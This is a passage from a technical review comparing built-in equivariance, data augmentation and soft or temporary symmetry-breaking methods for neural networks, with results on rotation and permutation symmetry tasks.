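*Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) reports a more controlled comparison between a standard transformer and one with built-in symmetry under rotations, translations and reflections of space. Both models predicted the motion of three to ten rigid objects that fall and collide in a simulator, given the objects' positions at two earlier moments.

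In the data experiment, every model had the same training compute, and the dataset ranged from about 2 million to 200 billion tokens. Each token is one triangular face of an object's surface, so the smallest dataset had only about 370 scenes, which the models saw hundreds of thousands of times. Without augmentation, the standard transformer was much worse than the equivariant model on small datasets, but it was equally data-efficient when trained with augmentation and thousands of passes through the data.

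Augmentation made no difference when the model saw each scene only once. This makes sense if the scenes already come in every orientation, because rotating a new scene gives another equally likely scene. By the same reasoning, shuffling lists that already arrive in random order helps only if training reuses them.

The compute experiment used effectively unlimited data and budgets from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. The best achievable loss at budget C was about

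1.03 / C^0.268 for the standard transformer, and
0.14 / C^0.236 for the equivariant one.

The equivariant model's loss was about half the standard transformer's throughout. On these curves, the standard transformer would need about 21 times as much compute to match it at the smallest budget, and 9 times as much at the largest. The drop from 21 to 9 may not be real, because the uncertainty ranges of the two curves' exponents overlap.

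The practical advantage could be much smaller than these figures, which are based on idealised operation counts. Models with the same count differed by up to a factor of ten in training time, and the equivariant transformer's many small operations used the hardware inefficiently. The study also covered only one task, and its largest training budget was about a million times smaller than those of the largest language models of 2024. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules, uses augmentation instead of a rotation-equivariant architecture.

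Brehmer and colleagues left positional encodings out of both transformers because the faces of an object have no order. Even the model they call non-equivariant was therefore permutation equivariant, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when augmentation has to replace that symmetry.

### Orientations that training never covered

The comparison changes when the test data contain transformations that were missing from training. Suppose a network trains on lists sorted by date and later receives them in another order. If the correct labels move with the items, an equivariant network has exactly the same error on both, because

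‖f(PX) − PY‖ = ‖P(f(X) − Y)‖ = ‖f(X) − Y‖.

This holds whatever the weights are. It guarantees that the error is the same across orders, but not that the error is small.

In *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, Wang (2026) compares small rotation-equivariant and unconstrained networks that predict the motion of three-dimensional point clouds. The training data covered only a quarter turn of rotation about one axis. With 512 examples, the equivariant network had a relative error of 0.43 on both familiar and unfamiliar orientations, where 1 is the error of predicting no change. An unconstrained network with 7.4 times as many weights had a lower error on familiar orientations, 0.22, but its error on unfamiliar ones was 3.15.

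More data from the same quarter turn did not solve the problem. When Wang gave the unconstrained network more training steps as the dataset grew, its error on unfamiliar orientations fell until about 2,000 examples and then rose again. Augmentation with all rotations worked much better. The network's error on unfamiliar orientations was then 1.06 to 1.46 times its error on familiar ones, and with enough data it fell below the equivariant network's. The unconstrained network had lacked examples from all orientations, which someone who knows the symmetry can supply. Even with augmentation, the network never became exactly equivariant.

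A network that is almost equivariant can lose much of this protection. In *Using and Abusing Equivariance*, Edixhoven, Lengyel and van Gemert (2023) found that the size of the input image could break the symmetry of image networks designed for 90-degree rotations. For example, a pooling window two pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time skips the last column of an image five pixels wide. When the image is rotated, the window skips a different edge of the original. Changing the width by one pixel restores exact equivariance.

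The table shows percent accuracy on ordinary test images and average percent accuracy over all four orientations. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet contain mostly upright photographs, while PatchCamelyon contains microscope images of tissue, which have no natural orientation.

| Dataset and test | Ordinary network | Slightly broken symmetry | Exact symmetry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 93.20 | 94.80 | 93.41 |
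| CIFAR-10, four orientations | 52.68 | 79.19 | 93.41 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 70.00 | 72.48 | 72.55 |
| ImageNet, four orientations | 48.10 | 60.01 | 72.55 |
| PatchCamelyon, ordinary | 85.35 | 87.52 | 87.40 |
| PatchCamelyon, four orientations | 82.43 | 86.66 | 87.40 |

The CIFAR-10 average includes the upright images, so the slightly broken network's accuracy on the other three orientations was only about 74%. It beat the exact network on upright images because photographs are usually upright and it could learn to use that. The gain on PatchCamelyon was well within the variation between runs. Even there, the equivariance error in the network's last stage grew during training. Edixhoven and colleagues ask whether networks of this kind are improving or just exploiting unknown biases in the data.

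### When the order carries information

Shuffling can remove useful information even when the label doesn't depend on the order. Suppose every list is stored in descending order and the label is its largest entry. A network can get the label right by copying the first entry, but after shuffling, it has to compare all the entries.

*To Augment or Not to Augment?* (Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test for such asymmetries. The test randomly transforms half of the dataset and trains a classifier to tell the transformed examples from the originals. An accuracy near 50% on held-out examples means the classifier found no preferred orientation or order. If every example has one fixed arrangement, the best possible accuracy for a group of |G| transformations is 1 − 1/(2|G|), which is 87.5% for four rotations and almost 100% for permutations of ten items.

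They found strong preferences in several standard datasets, but these preferences did not always make augmentation harmful. The classifier recognised rotated examples with 94% accuracy in ModelNet40, a dataset of three-dimensional shapes to classify, and 90% in QM7b, a dataset of small molecules. In the table, higher is better for ModelNet40, and lower is better for the error in predicting a molecule's dipole moment, a vector describing how its charge is distributed.

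| Training and test data | ModelNet40 accuracy (%) | QM7b dipole error (0.001 atomic units) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither rotated | 78.1 | 100 |
| Training data rotated | 62.0 | 52 |
| Test data rotated | 16.9 | 161 |
| Both rotated | 62.4 | 53 |
| Rotation-equivariant network | 60.1 | 41 |

Augmentation lowered the shape classifier's accuracy on the original test set by 16 percentage points but nearly halved the error on molecules. A second test, which measured how well orientation alone predicts the label, helps explain the difference. On ModelNet40, orientation predicted the label with 12.5% accuracy, compared with 8.9% after random rotation. It gave almost no information about the molecules' dipole moments. When Lawrence and colleagues turned each molecule so that its dipole pointed along one axis, orientation became very informative and the equivariant network lost its advantage.

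They suggest that molecules also benefit because the same small groups of atoms occur in many orientations. In QM9, a larger collection of molecules, the classifier recognised rotated whole molecules 98% of the time but rotated neighbourhoods of atoms only 66% of the time. This explanation fits the results, but they have not shown that the repeated groups cause the benefit.

The theory covers linear regression with an exactly invariant target. If there are more examples than weights, augmentation always reduces the expected error, even when the inputs have a preferred order. For example, with 50 examples and a target proportional to the sum of ten input numbers, augmentation lowers the estimation error from 10/39 to 1/48 of the noise variance. Averaging a predictor after training has no such guarantee, as already shown. Augmentation can also increase the error if there are more weights than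 examples. This happens when a few order-dependent features correlate strongly with the features that determine the answer, because augmentation prevents the model from using the order-dependent ones.

### What changes for permutations

Lawrence and colleagues also report a direct test with permutations. In 2024, Gruver and others trained a language model to generate crystals as text, which requires listing the atoms in some order. Shuffling the atoms during training made the generated crystals worse, although the order has no physical meaning. Lawrence and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise shuffled lists, and it was right 95% of the time, so the original lists clearly followed a convention.

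The convention probably makes the text easier to predict. A random order of ten distinguishable atoms adds almost 22 bits that the model has to predict, and none of them describe the crystal. A model that predicts a property of a finished crystal doesn't have to predict the order, so this result is only weak evidence against shuffling for such a model.

Other direct evidence is mixed. On real data, redrawing random node identifiers every epoch, a form of augmentation, mostly failed to make graph networks ignore the identifiers. Trained tabular models, however, largely learned to ignore column order.

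Augmentation can cover only a tiny share of a list's possible orders. In 1,000 passes through a dataset, a list of ten items appears in at most 1,000 of its 3,628,800 orders, or 0.03%. For 20 items, the share is about one in 2.4 quadrillion.

A network may not need training on most of the N! orderings of an N-item list. If a predictor adds up one term per item, the ten rotations of a ten-item list are enough to put every item in every position. If it has a term for each pair of items, putting a given pair in every ordered pair of positions takes at least 90 orderings. For triples, the minimum is 720. Augmentation should therefore work well for functions that combine few items at a time and badly for those that depend on many items jointly. Similarly, permutation symmetry reduces the number of examples needed to learn low-degree polynomials by far less than a factor of N!.

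The main argument for augmentation, that it avoids specialised layers that need more compute, also largely doesn't apply to permutations. Rotation equivariance does require specialised layers, and the equivariant transformer of Brehmer and colleagues used about 61 operations per weight and token, compared with six in a standard transformer. Permutation equivariance only requires leaving out the positional encoding and the causal mask, or pooling with a sum. Augmentation would therefore use training time to teach a property that could have been built in.

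Wang's experiments with scenes of several objects provide weak evidence that built-in equivariance helps. One network processed every object with the same weights, and another took the whole scene as one list of numbers. When Wang moved the objects to new places, the first network's error did not change, while the second's rose by a factor of 4.7. But the first network also subtracted each object's position, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of permutation symmetry.

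Exact permutation equivariance is computationally demanding mainly when message passing is too weak for the task and a graph network has to keep a state for every pair of nodes. In that case, redrawing random node identifiers during training is a reasonable substitute for exact equivariance.

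## Can a network learn how much symmetry to keep?

A network can adjust its symmetry to the data if training penalises departures from equivariance instead of forbidding them. In tests where researchers controlled the asymmetry, such networks departed further from equivariance when the data were less symmetric. When the symmetry was exact, they usually did about as well as strictly equivariant networks. But training data alone can't show whether an asymmetry comes from the task or from data collection, and almost all the evidence concerns rotations and other geometric symmetries, not permutations.

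The methods below can leave some asymmetry in the finished network, unlike constraint relaxation, which always removes it before use.

### An equivariant layer with a penalised correction

Finzi, Benton and Wilson (2021), in *Residual Pathway Priors for Soft Equivariance Constraints*, write each layer's weight matrix as W = A + B, where A is equivariant and B is unconstrained. Training then minimises

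task loss + ‖A‖²/(2σ_a²) + ‖B‖²/(2σ_b²).

In the main experiments, σ_a² was 100,000 and σ_b² was 1, so training penalized weights in B far more than weights in A. The network uses B only where it lowers the task loss by more than it adds to the penalty. For a set of n items, A would be the equivariant layer with two weights and B an arbitrary n × n matrix.

Tests on two physics problems with rotation and reflection symmetry compared the soft network with a strictly equivariant one and an unconstrained one. When the symmetry was exact, the soft network did nearly as well as the strict one. When wind or other effects partly broke the symmetry, it beat both alternatives. When the networks were deliberately given the wrong symmetry, the strict network failed and the soft one matched the unconstrained one. Networks trained on the partly asymmetric data had a larger equivariance error than those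 trained on the symmetric data.

### One layer, many splits

The matrices A and B are not unique, because B can also represent equivariant functions. Consider a layer for two items that computes

(3x₁ + x₂, x₁ + 4x₂).

One split has A = (3.5x₁ + x₂, x₁ + 3.5x₂) and B = (−0.5x₁, 0.5x₂). Another has A = (3x₁ + x₂, x₁ + 3x₂) and B = (0, x₂). A third sets A to zero and puts everything in B. All three give the same layer, but the size of B, measured as the square root of its summed squared weights, is 0.71, 1 and 5.2 respectively. The size of B is therefore not a reliable measure of asymmetry.

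The penalties do determine a single split. At the minimum, B holds a fraction σ_b²/(σ_a² + σ_b²) of the layer's equivariant part, which is 1/100,001 with the settings above and half if the two penalties are equal. The overlap also means that the prior favours symmetry whatever values one chooses. Finzi and colleagues show that the equivariant directions of W have prior variance σ_a² + σ_b², while the others have only σ_b².

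### Relaxed weight sharing

Relaxed weight sharing confines the asymmetry to a few coefficients. A standard equivariant convolution applies the same kernel to every pair of positions that are related in the same way. *Approximately Equivariant Networks for Imperfectly Symmetric Dynamics* replaces that kernel with a mixture,

Ψ(g, h) = Σ_l w_l(h) Ψ_l(g⁻¹h),

where g is the output position and h the input position. If each w_l has the same value at every h, the layer is exactly equivariant. Training starts from equal values and penalises differences between them. Three kernels usually worked best.

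The paper leaves graph networks to future work, but the idea transfers easily to sets. Each item could have its own version of the layer's two weights, one for its effect on its own output and one for its effect on the other items' outputs. A hundred items would then need 200 weights, compared with 10,000 in an unconstrained matrix.

In the experiments, networks predicted the flow of simulated smoke. When the buoyancy varied in a way that broke the rotation symmetry, the prediction error was 0.80 with relaxed sharing, 0.96 with a residual pathway, 1.05 with strict equivariance and 1.21 with an ordinary convolutional network. The researchers also made ten datasets with increasing amounts of rotational asmymetry. The relaxed network's equivariance error matched the data's more closely than the other networks' errors did. On real ocean currents, however, strict, relaxed and ordinary networks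 performed about equally well.

### Penalising only the asymmetric part

Berndt and Stühmer (2026), in *Approximate Equivariance via Projection-Based Regularisation*, avoid the overlap between A and B. They keep a single unconstrained layer T and compute its equivariant part P(T) by group averaging. The objective is

task loss + λ_G ‖P(T)‖² + λ_⊥ ‖T − P(T)‖².

The two parts are orthogonal, so each layer splits into them in exactly one way. If λ_G and λ_⊥ are equal, the penalty is ordinary weight decay, which does not favor symmetry. Raising λ_⊥ increases the penalty on asymmetry.

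For a layer acting on a set, P(T) replaces every diagonal weight with the average diagonal weight and every off-diagonal weight with the average off-diagonal weight. This takes about n² additions, although the definition averages over n! permutations. In the two-item example, the asymmetric part is (−0.5x₁, 0.5x₂), with size 0.71.

Berndt and Stühmer prove that a function's largest equivariance error over the group, averaged over inputs, lies between one and two times the size of its asymmetric part. In the example, the error is 1.41, exactly twice the size of that part. For a deep network, they derive only an upper bound on the error from the separate layers. The asymmetric parts of several layers can cancel, as in the three-neuron network that was invariant as a whole although its layers were not equivariant. A penalty on every layer therefore also discourages some harmless asymmetry.

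An alternative is to penalise the outputs directly. *Relaxed Equivariance via Multitask Learning* (2024) adds an unconstrained network's equivariance error, measured on randomly sampled transformations, to its training loss. This requires extra passes through the network. Berndt and Stühmer compared penalties for 90-degree rotation symmetry in networks that remove metal artefacts from CT scans. A similar sampled penalty raised the time per epoch from 1,108 to 2,011 seconds, while the projection penalty raised it to 1,202. With the projection penalty, the signal-to-noise ratio was slightly better than without it in two of three networks and slightly worse in the third.

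Three medical classification tasks showed more clearly when a soft symmetry helps. The table gives test accuracy for networks based on three-dimensional rotations.

| Network | Lung nodules | Synapses | Organs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary convolution | 0.873 | 0.716 | 0.920 |
| Strictly equivariant | 0.873 | 0.738 | 0.607 |
| Residual pathway | 0.801 | 0.695 | 0.936 |
| Projection penalty | 0.862 | 0.774 | 0.933 |

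Strict equivariance greatly reduced accuracy on the organ task because it kept the network from telling left from right. The soft methods recovered the lost accuracy, but a small λ_⊥ worked best for organs and a larger one for the other two tasks, so someone still had to choose how strongly to prefer symmetry.

### Learning the penalty for each layer

Manolache, Chamon and Niepert (2025), in *Learning (Approximately) Equivariant Networks via Constrained Optimization*, adjust the penalty during training. Each layer computes

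f_eq + γ f_neq,

where f_eq is equivariant, f_neq is unconstrained and γ is a learned number. For exactly symmetric tasks, they impose the constraint γ = 0 gradually:

1. Training starts with γ = 1 and a multiplier λ = 0.
2. Each step changes γ in the direction that lowers task loss + λγ.
3. Each step also adds a multiple of γ to λ, so the pressure towards zero grows for as long as γ stays positive.

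If the data conflict with the symmetry, γ may oscillate around zero, or it may settle while λ stays large. Manolache and colleagues treat either pattern as a sign that the constraint is too strict. They then relax it to |γ| ≤ u, where u is a learned slack with its own penalty. At the solution, u is proportional to λ, which measures how much the loss would fall if the constraint were looser.

For example, suppose the task loss is (γ − 0.4)² and the penalty on slack is u²/2. The task loss alone would set γ to 0.4. With the penalty added, γ and u both settle at about 0.27, so the layer keeps two-thirds of the asymmetry that best fits the training data.

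A nonzero γ does not mean the symmetry is broken, because the branch f_neq can also represent equivariant functions, an overlap it shares with the residual pathway. Halving γ and doubling the output of f_neq also leaves the layer unchanged. Manolache and colleagues prove that a small γ limits the equivariance error, but only if the branches stay within fixed bounds.

### A coefficient that depends on the data's symmetry

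Pertigkiozoglou, Petrache and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Equivariant Constraint Modulation*, set each layer's coefficient by testing whether the data look symmetric. Let z be the layer's input and y the correct final answer. A small network r assigns a score to each pair (z, y), and the method computes

r(z, y) − average of r(gz, gy),

where g runs over a few transformations that generate the whole group. Each layer keeps a running average h of this difference, and a function of h that is zero at h = 0 gives the coefficient α of the layer's unconstrained part.

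If (z, y) and (gz, gy) are equally likely, the two terms have the same average. Then h tends to zero, the unconstrained part disappears and the layer becomes equivariant. In general, for a one-dimensional h, the coefficient converges to a value with

|α| ≤ 2B · W₁(p, p_G).

Here B limits how quickly r can change, p is the distribution of the pairs (z, y), and p_G is that distribution averaged over the group. W₁ is the average distance the pairs would have to move to turn p into p_G. The theorem applies only if the learned parts of the network converge by the end of training. It covers the symmetric group, which needs only two generators: a swap of the first two items and a cyclic shift of all of them.

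The guarantee concerns the distribution of the data, not the target function. Subtracting the mean is perfectly equivariant, but if every training list is in descending order, p differs from p_G and the bound allows a nonzero α. A finite training set causes the same problem unless training reshuffles each list, because a thousand lists drawn from a symmetric distribution, each stored in one order, do not themselves form a symmetric distribution.

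Pertigkiozoglou and colleagues compared results on two versions of the ModelNet40 shapes. With randomly rotated shapes, the coefficients fell to nearly zero and accuracy was 80%. With shapes in their standard poses, some coefficients stayed well above zero and accuracy reached 90%. The strictly equivariant network scored 68% on both versions. A residual pathway gave 77% on the rotated shapes and 89% on the standard poses.

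### An asymmetric path that stays separate

These methods let the unconstrained part interact with the equivariant part in many layers and adapt its strength to the data. Jeong, Jang and Kim (2026), in *Asymmetry Tunneling Beyond Adaptive Equivariance Relaxation*, ask whether such careful control is necessary. They run a separate unconstrained path beside a strictly equivariant network and restrict it in three ways:

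- Gradients don't flow from the extra path back into the equivariant network.
- The path adds its output only once, after the last equivariant layer.
- A gate multiplies that output by a number that shrinks as the training loss falls.

The network is trained on the task loss alone. The size of the path's contribution is then measured relative to the equivariant network's own representation. A ratio below 0.05 counts as collapse, and a ratio of 0.1 or more counts as survival. The gate does not strictly limit the contribution, because the path can produce larger outputs to offset a shrinking gate.

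The table compares the methods' mean squared errors on three tasks. One, predicting the motion of charged particles, has exact rotation symmetry. The other two, which involve predicting human motion from recordings, have imperfect symmetry.

| Network | Particles | Running | Walking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strictly equivariant | 0.0056 | 0.339 | 0.081 |
| Learned multipliers with slack | 0.0038 | 0.238 | 0.074 |
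| Recurrent modulation | 0.0037 | 0.226 | 0.066 |
| Separate restricted path | 0.0063 | 0.228 | 0.070 |

On the particle task, the separate path's ratio fell to 0.008, and its error matched that of its own equivariant baseline, also 0.0063. The adaptive methods improved on their baseline, but asymmetry can't be the reason, because learned multipliers still reached an error of 0.0038 after Manolache and colleagues deleted the unconstrained branches. On the running task, the ratio was 0.35, and the separate path did about as well as the adaptive methods. This supports the claim by Jeong and colleagues that capturing useful asymmetry doesn't require adaptive control, but it doesn't show that the adaptive methods miss any useful asymmetry.

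A surviving path is also weak evidence of asymmetry. Jeong and colleagues trained and tested a classifier on scans of real objects under random three-dimensional rotations, so orientation carried almost no information about the class. The path still survived, with a ratio of 0.18, and accuracy rose from 78.5% to 79.5%. The path's extra capacity is a likely explanation. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge this objection and say that their measurements don't establish a particular cause.

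On one dataset of pedestrian movements, the path almost vanished, but the average prediction error was 0.20, versus 0.18 for the baseline. Differences of that size can therefore arise without the path contributing at prediction time.

### Task or accident?

Asymmetry that lowers the training loss may be no more than noise. Yeh, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariance Discovery by Learned Parameter-Sharing*, give an exact formula for a simple case. Suppose one estimates ten numbers θ₁, …, θ₁₀ from n noisy measurements of each, with noise variance σ². Estimating each number separately gives a total squared error of 10σ²/n. Using one shared estimate for all ten gives

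σ²/n + Σ(θᵢ − θ̄)²,

where θ̄ is their average. With 50 measurements, sharing is better if the squared differences add up to less than 0.18σ². With 500, the threshold drops to 0.018σ². The best amount of symmetry thus depends on how much data there is, as well as on the task. A network that keeps an exact symmetry on a small dataset has not shown that the task is symmetric.

Training loss can't show how much symmetry to keep, because separate estimates always fit the training data at least as well as a shared one. Yeh and colleagues therefore fit the weights on one part of the data and choose which weights to share on another. Their theory suggests that, for this simple problem, the second part may need to be larger. The slack method of Manolache and colleagues instead balances training loss against a fixed penalty on slack, so its results still need to be checked on held-out data.

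A network that starts out symmetric may still lose that symmetry during training. *Discovering Symmetry Breaking in Physical Systems with Relaxed Group Convolution* (2023) proves that when relaxed weights start out equal and the network learns to map an input x to an output y, it stays equivariant to the transformations that leave both x and y unchanged. An irregular example has almost no such transformations, so the theorem guarantees almost none of the symmetry, even if the task is perfectly symmetric.

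Testing on held-out data from the same source can show that a network has fitted noise, but not that it relies on a convention shared by the training and test data. The test shapes in ModelNet40 have the same standard poses as the training shapes, and the ordinary classifier described earlier failed only when the test shapes were rotated and the training shapes were not. The asymmetry that raised accuracy from 68% to 90% may suit a catalogue of upright models but cause errors in a robot that finds objects lying on their sides.

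Telling a convention from a real asymmetry requires rearranging examples and determining the correct answers again. For lists, this means collecting new lists in a different order and labelling them from scratch. Shuffling an old list together with its labels is valid only if the order is known to be an artefact of storage, because otherwise it assumes the symmetry being tested. If the soft network loses its advantage over an equivariant one on the new examples, it was relying on a convention.

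The motion recordings would suit such a test because each dataset contains a single person. Jeong and colleagues found that the separate path mainly restored forward movement, and the rest of its effect was concentrated in the lower legs around the time a foot touches the ground. This fits a real asymmetry, since the floor and gravity have a fixed direction. But the network could also have learned which way this person tended to run across the room. Rotating the test recordings about the vertical axis would separate the two explanations, because it changes the running direction but not the floor or gravity. If the floor is the cause, giving an equivariant network the vertical direction as an input might work as well as learning to violate the symmetry, as it did for the pendulum.

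The suspected asymmetry must also affect the new arrangements. In a controlled test of a residual pathway, Wang broke the symmetry along the vertical axis and pointed out that rotations about that axis would not reveal the break, so even a strictly equivariant network could fit such data. Similarly, if a list consists of two kinds of item that play different roles, shuffling items within each kind can't reveal the difference.

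The comparison should use a separately trained equivariant network of similar capacity. Deleting the asymmetric part of a finished network can be misleading. When Berndt and Stühmer did this to three ordinarily trained CT networks, one network's signal-to-noise ratio fell from 42.1 to 23.6 decibels, while the other two changed by 1 decibel or less. The large drop shows that this network had come to depend on its asymmetric weights, but it doesn't show that the task requires them.

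### The evidence on permutations

In the clearest test with permutations, Yeh and colleagues trained a network to add sequences of numbers written as words and to learn which positions should share weights. The network recovered full permutation invariance for sequences of two and four numbers, but only part of it for longer ones. Its prediction error was still about as low as that of a network with the correct sharing built in.

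In another version of the task, the numbers in every other position counted as negative. The answer then stays the same only if numbers move within the positive positions or within the negative ones. The network's error was again close to that of a network with the correct sharing built in. A rival method that learns which random permutations to apply did badly because it rarely drew a suitable one. With ten positions, only 0.4% of all permutations preserve the answer.

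Other evidence is more limited. *Regularizing Towards Permutation Invariance in Recurrent Models* (2020) adds a penalty on order dependence to networks that read items one at a time, and the penalty's strength sets how close they come to invariance. Finzi and colleagues used a soft symmetry for cyclic permutations of the four legs of a simulated robot. It helped the robot learn to move from fewer trials, but it made a model of the robot's motion less accurate. Over 100 steps, that model's relative error was 20%, compared with 16% for an unconstrained network.

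The experiments with the projection penalty, learned multipliers, recurrent modulation and the separate path all concern geometric symmetries. For sets, two of these methods would take little computation to try. The projection penalty needs only two averages per weight matrix, and recurrent modulation needs only two reorderings per example.

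## Does breaking symmetry only during training make optimisation easier?

Breaking a symmetry during training and restoring it before use can produce a better equivariant network than enforcing the symmetry throughout. The largest gains in the studies below were 12 to 13 percentage points, for a small network that classifies rotated shapes. Stronger classifiers gained about a point or less. Changing the optimiser also improved some equivariant networks by several points without breaking any symmetry. Nearly all the experiments test rotations or translations, although the clearest theory of why training gets stuck is about permutations.

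### How training gets stuck

Xie and Smidt (2025), in *A Tale of Two Symmetries*, show that an equivariant network can contain a perfect solution that gradient descent can't reach from some starting points. A small case makes the reason visible. Take three interchangeable numbers and the network

σ(ax₁ + bx₂ + bx₃) + σ(bx₁ + ax₂ + bx₃) + σ(bx₁ + bx₂ + ax₃),

where σ(z) = max(z, 0). Each neuron gives weight a to its own item and b to the other two. If the target is σ(x₁) + σ(x₂) + σ(x₃), then a = 1 and b = 0 is perfect. For independent standard Gaussian inputs, however, there is a second minimum near a = −0.32 and b = 0.66, with a mean squared error of about 0.05. Every path from there to the perfect solution crosses the line a = b, where the error is at least 0.48. Gradient descent with small steps only goes downhill, so it stays where it is.

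The line a = b acts as a wall because all three neurons are identical on it. Identical neurons receive identical updates, so they remain identical. (This requires a suitable scaling of a and b. Other scalings bend the boundary without removing it.)

With only two items, the wall does no harm, because exchanging a and b just swaps the two neurons, and both sides of the line contain the same functions. With three items, the exchange turns a neuron with weights (1, 0, 0) into one with weights (0, 1, 1), so the two sides contain different functions.

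Xie and Smidt prove that such a wall implies a second minimum under certain regularity conditions. They also trained small networks to imitate a "teacher" network of the same design, which guarantees that a perfect solution exists. Training reached that solution from some starting points but ended in a worse minimum from others.

Removing the constraint at the worse minimum turned it into a saddle, a point from which the loss falls in some directions. The network left the saddle by breaking the symmetry. Its equivariance error rose and then returned to zero, while the loss kept falling. The final weights were the teacher's with the neurons reordered. For example, neuron 1 might correspond to item 2, neuron 2 to item 3 and neuron 3 to item 1. The reordered network computes the same function, but the original constraint forbids it because swapping items 1 and 2 now exchanges neurons 1 and 3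 instead of neurons 1 and 2.

A method that adds an asymmetric part and later deletes it must end with the hidden neurons in their original arrangement, so it can escape a bad minimum only if a and b cross the line while the network is asymmetric. Xie and Smidt suggest letting this arrangement change as well, but they do not establish when relaxation turns a bad minimum into a saddle.

Walls of this kind may be less common in larger networks. If each item has 64 features, a and b each become a list of 64 weights, and the neurons are identical only if 64 equalities hold instead of one. Training can go around the set of weights where they all hold, just as a path in three dimensions can go around a line but not a plane. The theorem then no longer guarantees a second minimum.

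*Optimization Dynamics of Equivariant and Augmented Neural Networks* (Nordenfors, Ohlsson and Flinth, 2023) proves a more general result about a constrained network and an unconstrained one trained on transformed copies of the data. Under a condition that many common architectures meet, the two have the same stationary points among equivariant networks. However, a point can be a stable minimum for the constrained network and unstable for the unconstrained one, because the loss may fall only in directions that break the symmetry. The gradient has no component in those directions at an exactly equivariant point, so the unconstrained network needs a small perturbation to leave it, which an asymmetric branch or input can provide.

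The constraint doesn't always create bad minima. Duan and Montúfar (2025), in *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks*, study networks without activation functions, trained to minimise squared error. They show that with invariance built in, every critical point other than the global optimum is a saddle. The bad minimum in the three-item example therefore depends on the nonlinear function σ.

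Dropping the constraint temporarily may also add little to what a network has to learn. For three unconstrained models, *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance* (2025) compares the part of the loss due to broken rotation symmetry with the rest of the loss. The condition number, the ratio of the steepest to the shallowest curvature, was roughly 10 to 1,000 times smaller for the symmetry part. A smaller ratio makes gradient descent more efficient, so these models could learn the symmetry more easily than the rest of the task. The measurements cover only a small share of each model's weights, early in training.

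### Dense layers that fade out

Pertigkiozoglou, Chatzipantazis and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Equivariant Model Training via Constraint Relaxation*, replace each equivariant layer during training with

f_eq(x) + θWx,

where W is an unconstrained matrix. The coefficient θ rises from 0 to 1 by the middle of training and then falls back to 0. One penalty limits the size of Wx, and another limits how far W departs from equivariance. At the end, they delete W and keep the equivariant layers.

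The main test used VN-PointNet, a small network whose output doesn't depend on a shape's rotation or the order of its points. On ModelNet40 shapes with 300 points each, the method raised accuracy from 66.4% to 74.5%. Both penalties and the schedule mattered. Without the penalties, the network came to depend on W and lost accuracy when W was removed. Keeping θ constant instead of following the schedule caused a similar drop.

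The method helped small networks most. For Equiformer, a stronger network that predicts molecular energies, the error fell from 5.3 to 5.2 millielectronvolts for aspirin and from 4.5 to 4.1 for salicylic acid, and didn't change for benzene.

Asymmetry in the data can also cancel the benefit. In their later work on recurrent modulation, Pertigkiozoglou and colleagues tested a similar fixed schedule on two versions of ModelNet40. It raised VN-PointNet's accuracy from 68% to 72% on randomly rotated shapes, but on shapes in their standard poses it reached only 67%, compared with 68% for the strict network. The added layers probably learned to use the standard poses, and the network lost this knowledge when they were removed.

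For permutations, dense layers would require a lot of memory and computation. An equivariant layer for 300 items with c features each has about 2c² weights, while a dense layer that mixes all the items has 90,000c², or 45,000 times as many.

### A positional encoding that fades out

Michaeli and colleagues avoid this drawback by changing only the input. They add λγp to the data x or concatenate the two, where p is a positional encoding. The coefficient λ either falls steadily from 1 to 0 or rises first and then falls. The scale γ starts at 1, and training adjusts it along with the weights. A penalty discourages a large λγp. Including γ changes the first section's bound on the equivariance error to 2λ|γ|Mᴸ‖p‖, which still reaches zero when λ does.

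The table compares the method with dense layers on randomly rotated ModelNet40 shapes. VN-DGCNN is a stronger network with the same symmetries as VN-PointNet.

| Network and training | Accuracy (%) | Weights in training (millions) | Seconds per epoch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VN-PointNet, strict | 67.5 | 1.97 | 27.6 |
| VN-PointNet, dense layers | 74.0 | 8.98 | 97.6 |
| VN-PointNet, encoding added to input | 79.6 | 1.97 | 27.9 |
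| VN-DGCNN, strict | 88.3 | 2.90 | 61.2 |
| VN-DGCNN, dense layers | 88.6 | 8.83 | 181.7 |
| VN-DGCNN, encoding beside input | 88.6 | 2.90 | 61.7 |

The encoding raised VN-PointNet's accuracy by 12 points with almost no overhead, while VN-DGCNN gained almost nothing from either method. The encoding still helped VN-PointNet with less training data, raising its accuracy from 64.5% to 77.2% with three-quarters of the training set and from 48.6% to 55.1% with a quarter.

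The two research groups disagree about how much dense layers slow training. Pertigkiozoglou and colleagues reported an increase from 75 to 80 seconds per epoch for VN-PointNet, whereas Michaeli and colleagues measured more than a threefold increase. Michaeli and colleagues suspect that fixed overhead, such as loading data, dominated the earlier timings.

Most of the benefit depends on learning γ. The next table shows VN-PointNet's accuracy with and without the encoding at test time, with no penalty on the encoding's size.

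| Scale γ | Schedule for λ | With encoding (%) | Without encoding (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed at 1 | Constant | 35.6 | 4.5 |
| Fixed at 1 | Falls to zero | 51.5 | 50.9 |
| Learned | Constant | 79.8 | 79.7 |
| Learned | Falls to zero | 80.4 | 80.4 |

With a fixed scale, fading out the encoding left accuracy well below the 67.5% of strict training, so temporary asymmetry does not help in itself, and too much of it does harm. With a learned scale, accuracy hardly depended on the schedule or on whether the encoding was still present. This suggests that training had already made the encoding unimportant, and that the schedule mainly guarantees exact symmetry at the end.

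### Temporary and lasting asymmetry

A network that stays asymmetric can use information that an equivariant one has to ignore. Michaeli and colleagues compared the two kinds of network on three tasks. One task uses Rapidash, another network for point clouds, whose asymmetric version receives the shape's orientation as an extra input. The ImageNet task uses a vision transformer designed to ignore cyclic shifts, in which pixels that leave one edge of the image reappear at the opposite edge. The smoke task has only approximate rotation symmetry.

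| Task and test | Strict | Asymmetric in training only | Asymmetric in use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rapidash, aligned shapes: accuracy (%) | 83.7 | 84.6 | 88.0 |
| Rapidash, randomly rotated shapes: accuracy (%) | 83.6 | 84.6 | 14.8 |
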